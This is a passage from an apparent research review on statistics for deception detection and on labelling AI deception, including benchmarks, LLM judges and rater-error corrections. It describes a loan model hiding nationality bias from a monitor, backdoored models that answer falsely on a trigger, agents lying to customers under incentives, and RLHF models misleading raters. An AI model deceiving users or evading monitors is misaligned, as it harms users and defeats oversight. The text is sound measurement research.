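Ramos's 95% intervals come from Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, with the number of raters as the sample size. This would be right if each person judged one item and no two people judged the same item. But in most detection studies, each person judges several items and many people judge the same ones.

The calculation treats each rater as one right or wrong answer. Alkhofi's 28% for 20 instructors becomes 5.6 correct out of 20, with an interval from 13% to 49.9%. Rounding up to six raises the upper end to 52%. Ramos does not count this result among those below 50%, even though the review's own table describes it as significantly below 50%.

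The two physical therapy raters who scored 97% and 99% were certainly not guessing. A score that rounds to 99% requires at least 67 statements, and a guesser has practically no chance of scoring that high on so many. But two people tell us little about other application readers, and the same formula gives an interval from about 33% to 100%, which includes the score expected from guessing.

In a study of restaurant reviews, 80 people made 800 judgments, and about half were correct. Using 80 as the sample size gives an interval for accuracy of 39% to 61%, which is also too wide and leaves room for considerable skill. If the 800 judgments were independent, the interval would be only about 47% to 53%. The true interval is probably somewhere in between, depending on how much the reviews differed.

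When many people judge few items, Ramos's method instead makes the margin of error too small. It gives a margin of only 4 points for the 576 readers who correctly identified a Hungarian story's author 66% of the time. If they had all read the same ten stories, and the stories varied as much as Högemann and colleagues' images, the margin would be about 15 points.

For the images themselves, the method happens to give nearly the right answer. Its margin is 9 points, and the variance formula gives about 7 for 104 raters and 50 images. Counting all 5,200 judgments as independent would give 1.3 points, which is far too small.

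Therefore, raters did not necessarily perform at chance in the 25 of Ramos's 34 cases where the interval includes 50%. Ramos acknowledges that a full analysis was impossible because most of the studies did not report accuracy for individual raters. An approximate correction would still need the number of items in each study and an estimate of how much the items varied.

### How much of the spread is noise

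The median study in Ramos's review had 41 raters, close to the median of 41.5 in Bond and DePaulo's. If it also had 16 items, like the median lie-detection study, and those items varied as much as the images, its margin of error would be about 12 points. If true accuracy were 55%, 95% of such studies would report between 43% and 67%, even if they all drew raters and items from the same populations. Many published figures differ by no more than that.

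Some of the spread reflects real differences, though. For human lies, the 54% average is so stable that Levine, Daiku and Masip can treat a result outside 45% to 65% as suspect if it comes from fewer than 500 judgments or only a few speakers. No comparable benchmark exists for AI-made content. The generators that Högemann and colleagues tested differed far more in detectability than human speakers seem to, and the frequent AI users in Russell and colleagues' study did far better than the other raters. An unusual figure may therefore accurately measure an unusual generator or group of raters.

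Recent data on text show clear variation between items. Tabach calculated how often judges chose each of his 41 documents as the human one of a pair, and the rates ranged from 29.8% to 76.5%. Each document appeared in about 98 comparisons on average, so chance would rarely move a rate by more than 10 points.

Some of the variation between Högemann and colleagues' images comes from differences between the five generators. Researchers can remove this variation from the margin of error by reporting each generator separately, but they then need enough images from each. If we treat a model's outputs like a speaker's messages, a study that makes claims about AI-generated images in general has to sample several generators and several images from each.

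A pilot study can provide rough values for the formula. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) had 100 people judge 12 videos each from a pool of 58, partly to see how difficult the videos were to identify, and kept 42 for the main study. The pilot produced only about 21 judgments per video, so the margin for a single video was around 22 points. That is precise enough to find videos that nearly everyone gets right, but not to rank the rest. Dropping unusual videos makes the remaining set more uniform. This reduces the margin but, as Judd and colleagues warn, limits the conclusions to similarly uniform videos.

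Suppose researchers want a margin of error of 5 points and expect items to vary as much as the images did. With fewer than 89 items, no number of raters is enough. With a pool of 200 items, 25 raters who each judge a different selection of 30 would be enough, provided each item gets about the same number of judgments. This design would require 750 judgments. Having 50 raters all judge the same 20 items would require 1,000 and give more than twice the margin of error. The researchers would need more raters if they also wanted precise hit and false-alarm rates, or if some raters used AI much more than others.

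## Labelling AI deception when intent cannot be observed

All the calculations so far assume that someone knows the right answer for every item. In a provenance study someone usually does, because the researchers generated the fakes themselves. Research on human liars comes close, since the researchers usually tell the speakers when to lie. But nobody has a record of an AI system's intent, so researchers who want to test a deception detector or report how often a model deceives have to rely on labels from human raters or from an LLM judge (a language model that labels outputs).

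Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. They exclude flattery, for instance, because developers can measure it and train it away without determining what the model intended.

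We usually infer intent by combining beliefs, desires and actions, since knowing two of them helps us guess the third. An animal's desires are fairly obvious, so we can work out what a dog believes from what it does about food. Smith and colleagues point out that a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain. A model that only chats also takes no actions apart from its statements. If a man says a safe is empty and then sneaks off to open it, his action shows what he believed, but if a chatbot contradicts itself, it is not obvious which statement reflects its belief.

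### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

Behavior that misleads someone may be only a conditioned response. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications through reinforcement learning. It summarized each application, and a second copy of the model used the summary to make the decision. The training data rewarded decisions that favored certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored countries in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch.

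The model may have planned this concealment, or training may have given it a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities, much as an opossum plays dead without reasoning about what the predator will think. Smith and colleagues expect that it is a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they say that finding out would take further investigation. Their general approach is to change the circumstances and see whether the behavior adapts. For example, researchers could tell the loan model that nobody will check its summaries for bias. If it then mentioned nationality openly, that would suggest planning.

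Role-play causes a different problem. MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that it was, but also described itself snapping to attention and holding his gaze. MASK would count the answer as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real, since the reply reads like fiction, and a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue is not lying to the reader.

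They tested this by asking several Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use. Most of the models rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who would write them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The questions may have drawn attention to the prompts' artificiality, so the answers do not prove that a model treats the scenario as fiction when responding to it.

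Models can also give false answers because they are following instructions. In another test that Smith and colleagues examined, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says a correct answer will help him build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it was trying to disrupt his plan. Since it told him this, it probably wasn't trying to fool him. It may have been trying to refuse while still giving the letter he demanded.

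Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes instead of making it lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and with the MASK prompts it almost always identified itself as Gemini again once the researchers said it could stop role-playing. Someone who labels the Qwen claim a lie assumes that Gemini still believed it was Gemini, but the researchers think it more likely that the prompt had changed this belief.

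### Ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They find all of them useful but none sufficient.

| Workaround | Advantage | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label known falsehoods and ignore intent | Known falsehoods are easier to elicit than strategic deception | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts |
| Use the model's written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive is usually clear evidence | Deception that the model does not write down gets the label "honest" |
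| Train a model to lie or to hold a chosen belief | Researchers know what they trained it to do | The lying may be a reflex, and the belief may not have taken hold |
| Study models in realistic tasks | Actions can contradict words | Each case has more possible explanations |
| Develop detectors on simple cases and hope that they generalize | This has often worked in machine learning | Nobody can check that it worked without labeled cases of strategic deception |

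Labeling only known falsehoods also misses deception by omission.

Written reasoning is the most convenient source of evidence, and Smith and colleagues consider labels based on it sound for current models. They expect such labels to become less reliable as models get better at planning without writing the plan down. A detector trained only on written plans may also just recognize the language of planning.

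### How recent benchmarks use human labels

In *DECOR*, Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) needed reliable labels to test a deception detector. They took 600 scenarios from DeceptionBench, a benchmark whose labels came from an LLM judge, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 produce a "thought" and a response for each. Two experts in AI deception independently labeled both parts, counting invented facts, concealed risks and evasive wording as deception. They agreed on 91.8% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.836, but agreement varied by domain.

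| Domain (120 responses each) | Agreement | Kappa | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 96.7% | 0.933 | 4 |
| Healthcare | 95.8% | 0.913 | 5 |
| Social interactions | 94.2% | 0.877 | 7 |
| Entertainment | 94.2% | 0.868 | 7 |
| Education | 78.3% | 0.554 | 26 |

By a common convention, a kappa above 0.80 indicates almost perfect agreement. Education accounts for more than half of the disagreements about responses. Cai and colleagues explain that strategic vagueness was hard to distinguish from the simplification that teaching often requires. This is a disagreement about purpose, and more careful reading may not resolve it.

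The experts settled all 86 disagreements about thoughts and responses through discussion, and the agreed labels became the gold standard. In education, 26 responses (22%) were disputed, so different decisions about them could have changed the deception rate by up to 22 points. The detector also scored lowest in education, possibly because it made more mistakes there or because the labels were less reliable.

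The labels also show the risk of relying on written reasoning. The experts labeled 284 responses as deceptive but only 237 thoughts, so at least 47 deceptive responses came with a thought that the experts did not label as deceptive.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-DeceptionBench*, studied deception in software engineering and avoided inferring intent. In their "active" scenarios, the user asks for something impossible, and the response counts as deceptive if the model recognizes the problem but presents the goal as achievable. The evidence that the model recognized the problem comes mainly from a "thought" it must write with its answer. If the model does not recognize the problem, the label is "hallucination or capability failure". In the "passive" scenarios, the user openly asks for help in misleading someone else, and any substantial help counts as deceptive.

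Two researchers independently labeled 50 active and 50 passive responses. They agreed on 92% of the active ones and 90% of the passive ones, and a third researcher settled the rest. In one passive case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a report announcing a successful deployment after the user had said that the deployment failed. The report could deceive its readers, but the model did not deceive the user, who knew the facts and had asked for the false claim. A deception rate from such cases measures willingness to help with deception rather than a tendency to deceive the user.

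The active cases can be hard to label even when raters can see the evidence. Under pressure to prove that a system had no defects, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 redefined a "zero-defect launch" as one with no open blocking defects within the scope of the tests. Liu and colleagues treat this as deceptive because the model did not clearly say that it had changed the standard. Another rater could see the narrower definition as a sensible reading of an impossible request.

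Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, used OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano as a monitor to label other models' responses, and compared its labels with the majority labels of student volunteers. The volunteers judged whether a response would leave the reader with a misleading impression, and were told not to infer intent. The monitor's instructions required evidence of a deliberate attempt to mislead. The two sets of labels matched well, but because their definitions differed, this agreement cannot confirm that either set identifies intent. The researchers note that "no ground-truth deception label exists for these responses".

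### Why agreement is not correctness

In a provenance study, researchers can discover that two raters agree and are both wrong. They can't do this for intent, because they have nothing to check the raters against. Agreement between raters therefore doesn't prove that their labels are accurate, since raters who share a definition will also share any mistakes it causes.

Suppose that 40 of 100 responses are real attempts to mislead, 20 are role-play without that intent, and 40 are honest. Two raters follow instructions to label any statement that contradicts the prompt as deceptive, which covers both the real attempts and the role-play. Each rater independently misapplies this rule to 5% of the responses. They will agree about 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80, but each will be right about intent only 77% of the time. They will also report a deception rate of 59% when the true rate is 40%.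 Adding raters or having them discuss their labels would not fix this unless someone questioned the rule.

Low agreement may mean that the definition does not cover the cases at hand, as in the education domain, so it does not prove inaccuracy either. Such a gap in the definition is useful to know about before calculating a deception rate.

LLM judges have the same limits, because researchers validate them against human labels. Liu and colleagues compared three judges with the final human labels and chose Kimi-K2.6, which matched 94 of the 100, while the others matched 88 and 89. On the passive responses, Kimi-K2.6 matched 48 of 50. The two researchers had disagreed on five of those, so if the third researcher sided with one of them each time, the two matched an average of 47.5 final labels. The judge therefore reproduced the labels about as well as the people who made them, which is the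 most such a test can show. Like the scores of raters who pass a screening test, its 94% is probably slightly too high, because it was chosen for that score.

Judges with the same instructions can differ in how much evidence they require. Asad and colleagues gave their monitor's instructions to three other models and had them label 600 responses, half of which the monitor had flagged. Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.39 to 0.80. The published agreement figures imply that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged about 47% of the responses, GPT-5.6 Luna 45% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 25%. A study using Gemini as its judge would have reported half as much deception in this sample as one using the original monitor.

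### What happens to unclear items

Volunteers in the study by Asad and colleagues could label an item "unclear", and the researchers excluded those items before comparing the volunteers' labels with the monitor's. On the remaining items, the monitor had an F1 score of 0.916 out of 1 for deceptive responses. F1 combines the share of the monitor's flags that the volunteers agreed with (94%) and the share of items the volunteers labelled deceptive that the monitor also flagged (89%).

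This score covers only the items that people found clear enough to label, but a monitor in use also has to handle the unclear ones. The published scores fit a set of 223 items in which the volunteers and the monitor both labeled 136 deceptive and 62 not deceptive, only the volunteers labeled 17 deceptive, and only the monitor labeled 8 deceptive. The table uses these counts to show what would happen if the study had put back different numbers of unclear items. It assumes that volunteers who had to choose would have called half of the unclear items deceptive, and that the monitor would have matched them only by chance.

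| Unclear items put back | F1 on deceptive items | Overall agreement | Possible share of deceptive items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 89% | 69% |
| 20 | 0.89 | 86% | 63% to 71% |
| 40 | 0.87 | 83% | 58% to 73% |
| 80 | 0.83 | 79% | 50% to 77% |

The last column gives a range, from the case where none of the unclear items is deceptive to the case where all of them are, instead of using the even split. Excluding unclear items or forcing raters to agree on a label hides this range. A study can still reasonably report the score on clear items, as long as it also gives the number of unclear items and the monitor's labels for them.

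### Assigned roles

Some researchers avoid asking raters about motives by giving the model a motive. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, had AI agents play a version of the game Among Us inside Minecraft. Two of the eight players are secretly imposters, who try to kill the others without being identified. The assigned roles determine who has a reason to deceive, and researchers can check an imposter's alibi against the game's records.

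A player's role does not determine what each action means. An imposter who wanders around may be trying to blend in or may be lost. Being lost is a realistic possibility, because imposters who could see only what was in front of them killed no one in ten games. Ahn and colleagues therefore still had to label individual acts. Two of them annotated 48 games and sorted the deception into 23 types, such as faking a task or inventing an alibi. The kappa for their agreement was 0.792, but they had also devised the categories, so outsiders might agree less. The team then used an LLM judge to label more games. The paper reports the judge's agreement with people as 0.709, but calls this figure a kappa in one place and a rank correlation in another.

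These labels are based partly on a private note in which the imposter states the purpose of an action, and this note has the same weakness as any other written reasoning. Role-play also remains a problem, because the agents are playing a game in which everyone expects some players to lie. As in RogueAI, a player assigned to deceive may also be telling the truth.

### Knowledge checks

Another approach is to establish that the model knew the fact it misstated. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, in which models act as customer-service agents. Each of its 112 cases includes a written policy and a customer record, and in 64 of them the customer is entitled to something, such as a refund. Before the conversation, the model states what the customer is owed, with no customer present and no business incentive. It then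 learns privately that the company would prefer a different outcome, but nobody tells it to lie. The researchers score a conversation only if the model's initial answer was correct.

Across the 15 models with stored conversations, agents made false claims in 21.9% of the scored conversations. Without the incentive, none of the 16 models with published results had a rate above 2.1%. The check makes it unlikely that a false denial came from ignorance, and the comparison suggests the incentive caused most of the false claims.

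However, the check tested only whether the agent knew what the customer was owed, not whether it knew about the fees or deadlines it might invent. Counting only conversations in which the agent never mentioned what the customer was owed reduces the rate from 21.9% to 14.7%. Even the lower rate may include conversations without a false denial, because the false claim may be about something else.

Neither rate establishes intent. An agent may have learned to favor whoever writes its instructions without considering what the customer will believe, or it may treat the customer, which was in fact another language model, as part of an exercise.

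People also had to validate GPT-5.1, the judge that identified the false claims. Two annotators labeled 60 items, and GPT-5.1 reached a kappa of 0.815 against their agreed labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better, at 0.883, but sometimes produced unusable output. When the researchers had Haiku grade stored conversations from three models, its deception rates differed from GPT-5.1's by 6.8 points on average and by as much as 16. Both judges found more lying when the agent had instructions to lie, so the comparison between agents with and without those instructions is more reliable than the rates themselves.

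The timing of a knowledge check can also change its result. Asad and colleagues asked models to rate the probability that their own answers were true. The models gave low ratings to most answers that the monitor flagged as deceptive. The researchers also tested models with a backdoor, a trained response to a hidden trigger. These models answered yes-or-no questions correctly until the user's message contained a trigger, such as a female name, and then often answered incorrectly. But two of them gave their false answers average ratings of 84% and 87%.

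A check before the trigger would show that these models knew the right answer, which would make the false answer look like a lie, but a check afterwards would suggest that they believed what they said. Smith and colleagues describe this problem of changed beliefs, which a single check cannot settle. Asking both before and after, and again in a new conversation, would at least reveal the conflict.

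### A procedure for labeling

Much of the confusion comes from asking raters for one verdict, "deceptive" or "not deceptive", when the answer depends on several facts. It is better to ask about falsehood, knowledge and intent separately, and to allow "unclear" as an answer to each.

To judge falsehood, raters should write down what a reader would believe after reading the response and compare it with the record. This also covers omissions. To judge knowledge, they need evidence that the model had the relevant fact, such as its presence in the prompt or consistent answers to neutral questions in several wordings. To judge intent, they should look for a stated plan, actions that contradict the model's words, and changes in behavior when a false belief would no longer serve the supposed goal. The table applies these questions to some of the cases above.

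| Case | False impression? | Did the model know? | Was it trying to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan summaries with a harsher tone | Yes, about the applicants | Unclear | Unclear without further tests |
| Secret service agent and the president | Yes, within the story | Yes, the facts were in the prompt | Unclear, may be fiction |
| Gemini claims to be Qwen | Yes | Unclear, the prompt may have changed its belief | Unclear |
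| Agent denies a refund after passing the knowledge check | Yes | Yes, before the conversation | Unclear without further tests |
| False deployment report on request | Yes, for the report's readers | Yes, the facts were in the prompt | It helped the user mislead others, but did not mislead the user |

A single "deceptive" label would hide the differences between these cases. Only a response with "yes" in all three columns should count as strategic deception. A study with many responses marked "yes, yes, unclear" can still report how often a model contradicts facts it knows, which is useful and requires no claim about intent.

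If possible, a different rater should answer each of the three questions, because someone who has just found a falsehood may be quicker to see a motive. Researchers should publish the agreement on each question before any discussion, broken down by domain, along with the number of unclear answers. High agreement on falsehood could otherwise hide poor agreement on intent. Researchers should give an LLM judge the same three questions and the option to answer "unclear". They should validate it on items they did not use to select it, and have a second judge label part of the data to show how much the deception rate depends on the choice of judge.

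## Correcting deception rates for rater error

Rater errors distort published estimates of how often a model deceives and how accurately a detector catches deception. Researchers who know how often their raters err can correct the first estimate with simple algebra. The second is harder to correct because it also depends on whether the detector makes the same mistakes as the raters.

Benchmarks commonly report the uncorrected figure. Liu and colleagues, for example, define a model's deception rate as the share of its responses labeled "deceptive".

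### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The responses that raters flag include deceptive ones that they caught and honest ones that they misjudged. If p is the true deception rate,

flagged share = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Solving for p gives

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) derived this correction for medical screening, where the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people are ill. The subtraction removes the flags that even a completely honest model would receive. The division is needed because the flagged share rises by less than one point for each extra point of deception. If the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, the divisor is zero and the flags contain no information about the true deception rate.

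Bond and DePaulo's raters had a hit rate of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 39%, so the divisor is only 0.08, the difference between the two. A flagged share of 40% therefore implies a true rate of 12.5%, while 41% implies 25%. If these raters flag 40% of 1,000 different responses, the 95% margin on the flagged share is about 3 points, but dividing by 0.08 increases it to 38 points. Raters with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate give a much more precise estimate. If they flag 12% of 1,000 different responses, the estimated true rate is 8.2%, with a margin of about 2.4 points.

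These margins treat the error rates as known. In practice, researchers estimate them from a sample of items with known answers, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to LLM judges and include this uncertainty:

variance of true rate = [F(1 − F) / n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f) / m₀ + p² × h(1 − h) / m₁] / (h − f)²

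F is the share of n responses that raters flagged, h is their hit rate, and f is their false-alarm rate. The sample with known answers contains m₀ honest items and m₁ deceptive ones. The table's last column uses 100 of each and omits a small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend.

| Raters | Flagged share | Corrected rate | Margin if error rates are known | Margin if they are estimates |
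|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and DePaulo's (47%, 39%) | 40% | 12.5% | 38 points | Over 100 points |
| Josephs and colleagues' baseline (73.3%, 28.1%) | 40% | 26% | 7 points | 17 points |
| Accurate raters (90%, 5%) | 12% | 8.2% | 2.4 points | 5.2 points |

The correction divides by the difference between the rate at which raters label deceptive items deceptive and the rate at which they label honest items deceptive. For raters as weak as Bond and DePaulo's, that difference is 8 points. If it were estimated from 200 items whose true status is known, its margin of error would be about 14 points, so the estimate would not establish that the divisor is above zero.

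The formula can also give impossible answers. If Bond and DePaulo's raters flagged 38% of responses, the corrected rate would be −12.5%. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) notes that negative estimates are common. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of LLM judges, 30 of 35 corrected accuracies were above 100%, and 28 of those had confidence intervals entirely above 100%. Chance can't explain so many, so the researchers kept the raw figures and treated the corrected ones as a sign that the method did not fit. Setting impossible values to 0% or 100% would have hidden the poor fit.

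### When the judge misses most cases

A low flagged share is reassuring only if the judge catches most defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that caught only about one in five defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. If that judge raised no false alarms, a flagged share of 10% would imply that about half of all cases were defective. The researchers had not measured its false-alarm rate, and their estimate of the defective share ranged from 29% to 56% depending on the rate they assumed. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and no correction can help there because either there were no defects or the judge missed them all.

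Some studies report precision, the share of flags that are correct, instead of a false-alarm rate. In that case, the true rate is the flagged share times precision, divided by the hit rate. According to a summary by AEI, an American think tank, OpenAI used a monitor with 81% precision and an 84% hit rate, and found deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of responses by its o3 model and 2.1% of those by GPT-5-thinking. If these are raw flag rates, the corrected rates are 4.6% and 2.0%.

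However, precision falls as deception becomes rarer, so the same precision figure may not hold for both models. If precision was 81% for o3, the monitor's false-alarm rate was about 1%. With that false-alarm rate, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a deception rate of 1.4% for GPT-5-thinking. That model would then have deceived about a third as often as o3, rather than a little under half as often.

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) multiplies the flag rate by precision but does not divide by the hit rate, so its estimate leaves out deceptive items that were never flagged. The researchers also checked small samples of unflagged items for misses, including 30 from each original model. Even if all 30 from a model had been honest, up to about one in ten of its unflagged items could still have been deceptive. An LLM judge did the checking, and the researchers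 did not compare its verdicts with human ones.

Studies can limit rater error by using raters only where nothing better is available. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment. Software verifies some violations from records, and an LLM judge reviews only the remaining cases. Suppose the software verifies violations in 10% of runs and the judge flags 20% of the rest. The raw total is 10% + 0.9 × 20%, or 28%. The verified 10% needs no correction, but if the judge has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, its 20% becomes 12.5% and the total falls to about 21%. A deception study could likewise count statements that contradict a log without correction, at least when it is measuring falsehood rather than intent.

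### How wrong labels distort a detector's score

Suppose raters label 90% of responses correctly, and researchers score a deception detector against those labels. A perfect detector will appear only 90% accurate because its answers will differ from the wrong labels, while a detector that makes the same mistakes as the raters will appear perfect.

| Detector | True accuracy | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
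| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong on 10% of responses, never the ones the raters got wrong | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong on 10%, independently of the raters | 90% | 82% |
| Wrong on exactly the responses the raters got wrong | 90% | 100% |

When detectors are scored against human raters' labels, one that shares the raters' mistakes can score higher than a perfect detector. Shared mistakes are likely when researchers train a detector on labels from the same raters, or when the detector and the raters rely on the same misleading clue, such as hedged language.

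If the detector's errors are independent of the raters', researchers can recover its true accuracy:

true accuracy = (apparent accuracy + label accuracy − 1) / (2 × label accuracy − 1)

For the third detector, this gives (0.82 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80, or 90%. For the fourth, it gives 112.5%, which shows that the errors were not independent. A smaller overlap in the errors would also inflate the estimate, but might leave it believable.

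When deception is rare, rater error lowers a detector's measured hit rate more than its measured accuracy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 responses are deceptive and raters are right 90% of the time on both kinds. They will label 90 deceptive responses and 90 honest ones "deceptive". A perfect detector flags only the 90 of those 180 that are deceptive, so it appears to miss half the deception.

### Items with known answers

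Researchers can estimate raters' hit rate and false-alarm rate by mixing calibration items, whose correct answers they already know, into the ordinary work without telling the raters which items these are.

Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten honest and ten deceptive items, then using the results to decide how many more of each to collect. When deception is rare, most flags come from the large number of honest responses, so the false-alarm rate matters most. For the accurate raters above, the method gives a ratio of about five honest items to one deceptive item. With 200 items in total, this ratio reduces the margin from 5.2 points to 4.4.

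One test of the correction used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. GPT-4.1-mini's raw verdicts gave biased win rates for all six chatbots tested, and the correction reduced the bias in every case. The 95% intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

It may be better to skip the judge and estimate the rate directly from the trusted labels. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if half the items are positive, a judge that is equally accurate on positive and negative items must be right at least 85% of the time to improve on this estimate. If 10% are positive, it must be right about 93% of the time, even with an unlimited supply of responses to judge. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough.

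Calibration items also have to be as difficult as the responses under study. Suppose raters catch 95% of blatant lies and 55% of subtle ones. A calibration set with equal numbers of each gives a hit rate of 75%, but if four fifths of a model's lies are subtle, the real hit rate is 63%. If raters flag 15% of responses and have a 5% false alarm rate, the corrected deception rate is 14% using the calibration hit rate and 17% using the real one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation, where the most widely seen posts may also be the hardest to classify.

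For deception, the harder problem is finding known answers. Lee and colleagues treat human judgment as the truth, which is reasonable for a question such as which answer people prefer. Asad and colleagues' monitor flagged 88.9% of the responses that volunteers labeled deceptive and 11.4% of those they labeled not deceptive. Correcting for these rates lowers a flagged share of 20% to 11%, but the corrected figure estimates only how many responses the volunteers would have called deceptive. Records and knowledge checks provide a firmer basis for correcting the rate of knowing falsehoods.

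### Estimating error rates without known answers

If several raters judge the same items, their pattern of agreement gives some evidence of their accuracy. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method for estimating that accuracy in 1979. Their model gives each item an unknown true label and each rater a separate hit rate and false-alarm rate. A computer starts with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then recalculates the probability that each item is deceptive, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

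A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose three raters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, equally often on deceptive and honest items, and that their errors are independent. The first and second will agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. For any two raters,

2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × first accuracy − 1) × (2 × second accuracy − 1)

The agreement rates for three pairs of raters give three equations, which are enough to estimate all three raters' accuracies without knowing the correct answers. However, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit the equations as well as 90%, 80% and 70%, so the method has to assume that raters are generally better than chance. If raters had the labels reversed, as readers of AI poetry apparently did, the method would reverse the answers too.

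The method also assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label. Suppose the second and third raters are each right 70% of the time but always give the same answer, while the first is right 90% of the time. The equations then estimate an accuracy of 100% for the two identical raters and 66% for the best rater. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a similar example in which two of three LLM judges share training data and prompts. Treating their votes as independent produces the wrong label even when every judge's true error rates are known.

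LLM judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the Dawid–Skene method 70.7%, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges. On another of the study's four datasets, Dawid–Skene did slightly better than a majority vote.

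More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on pairs of responses with known preferences. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the researchers' formula, k judges with an average correlation of r are worth

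k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

independent judges, or about 1.4 in this case. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared mistakes, so even this approach works best with some known answers.

### Error rates that differ between models

Using the same rater error rates to correct two models' results assumes that raters find both models equally easy to judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption with biology questions that had known answers. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the correction's divisor was 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

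| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting the raw result with the same error rates made it worse, because dividing by a small number magnified the mismatch. Using separate rates avoided a confident mistake, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

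Prediction-powered inference, the only method in the table to find the right direction, starts from trusted labels for a random sample of each model's responses:

rate = trusted rate in sample + w × (flagged share of all responses − flagged share of sample)

Suppose trusted labels show that 8% of the sample is deceptive, and the judge flags 11% of the sample and 12% of all responses. The estimate is then 8% + w × (12% − 11%), or 9% when the weight w is 1. When the judge is poor, w shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies only on the trusted labels, so it stays stable. This method needs a sample that represents the model's actual responses, whereas Rogan–Gladen can use a calibration set with a different share of deception if the error rates are the same. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's divisor, with an interval, before using shared error rates. In a second subject, mathematics,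 the divisors were not clearly different, but the shared correction still produced a difference of 6 to 9 points between two models that were almost equally accurate.

### Models trained for approval

The risk is greatest when training has rewarded one of the models for winning raters' approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a program imitating them, rate highly.

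Wen and colleagues gave human raters two tasks, sampled 250 questions for each, and paid more for correct verdicts. In the first task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five recruits, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which choice was right. In the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests.

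| Task | Source of the training reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All verdicts wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of human verdicts on this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions | Model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
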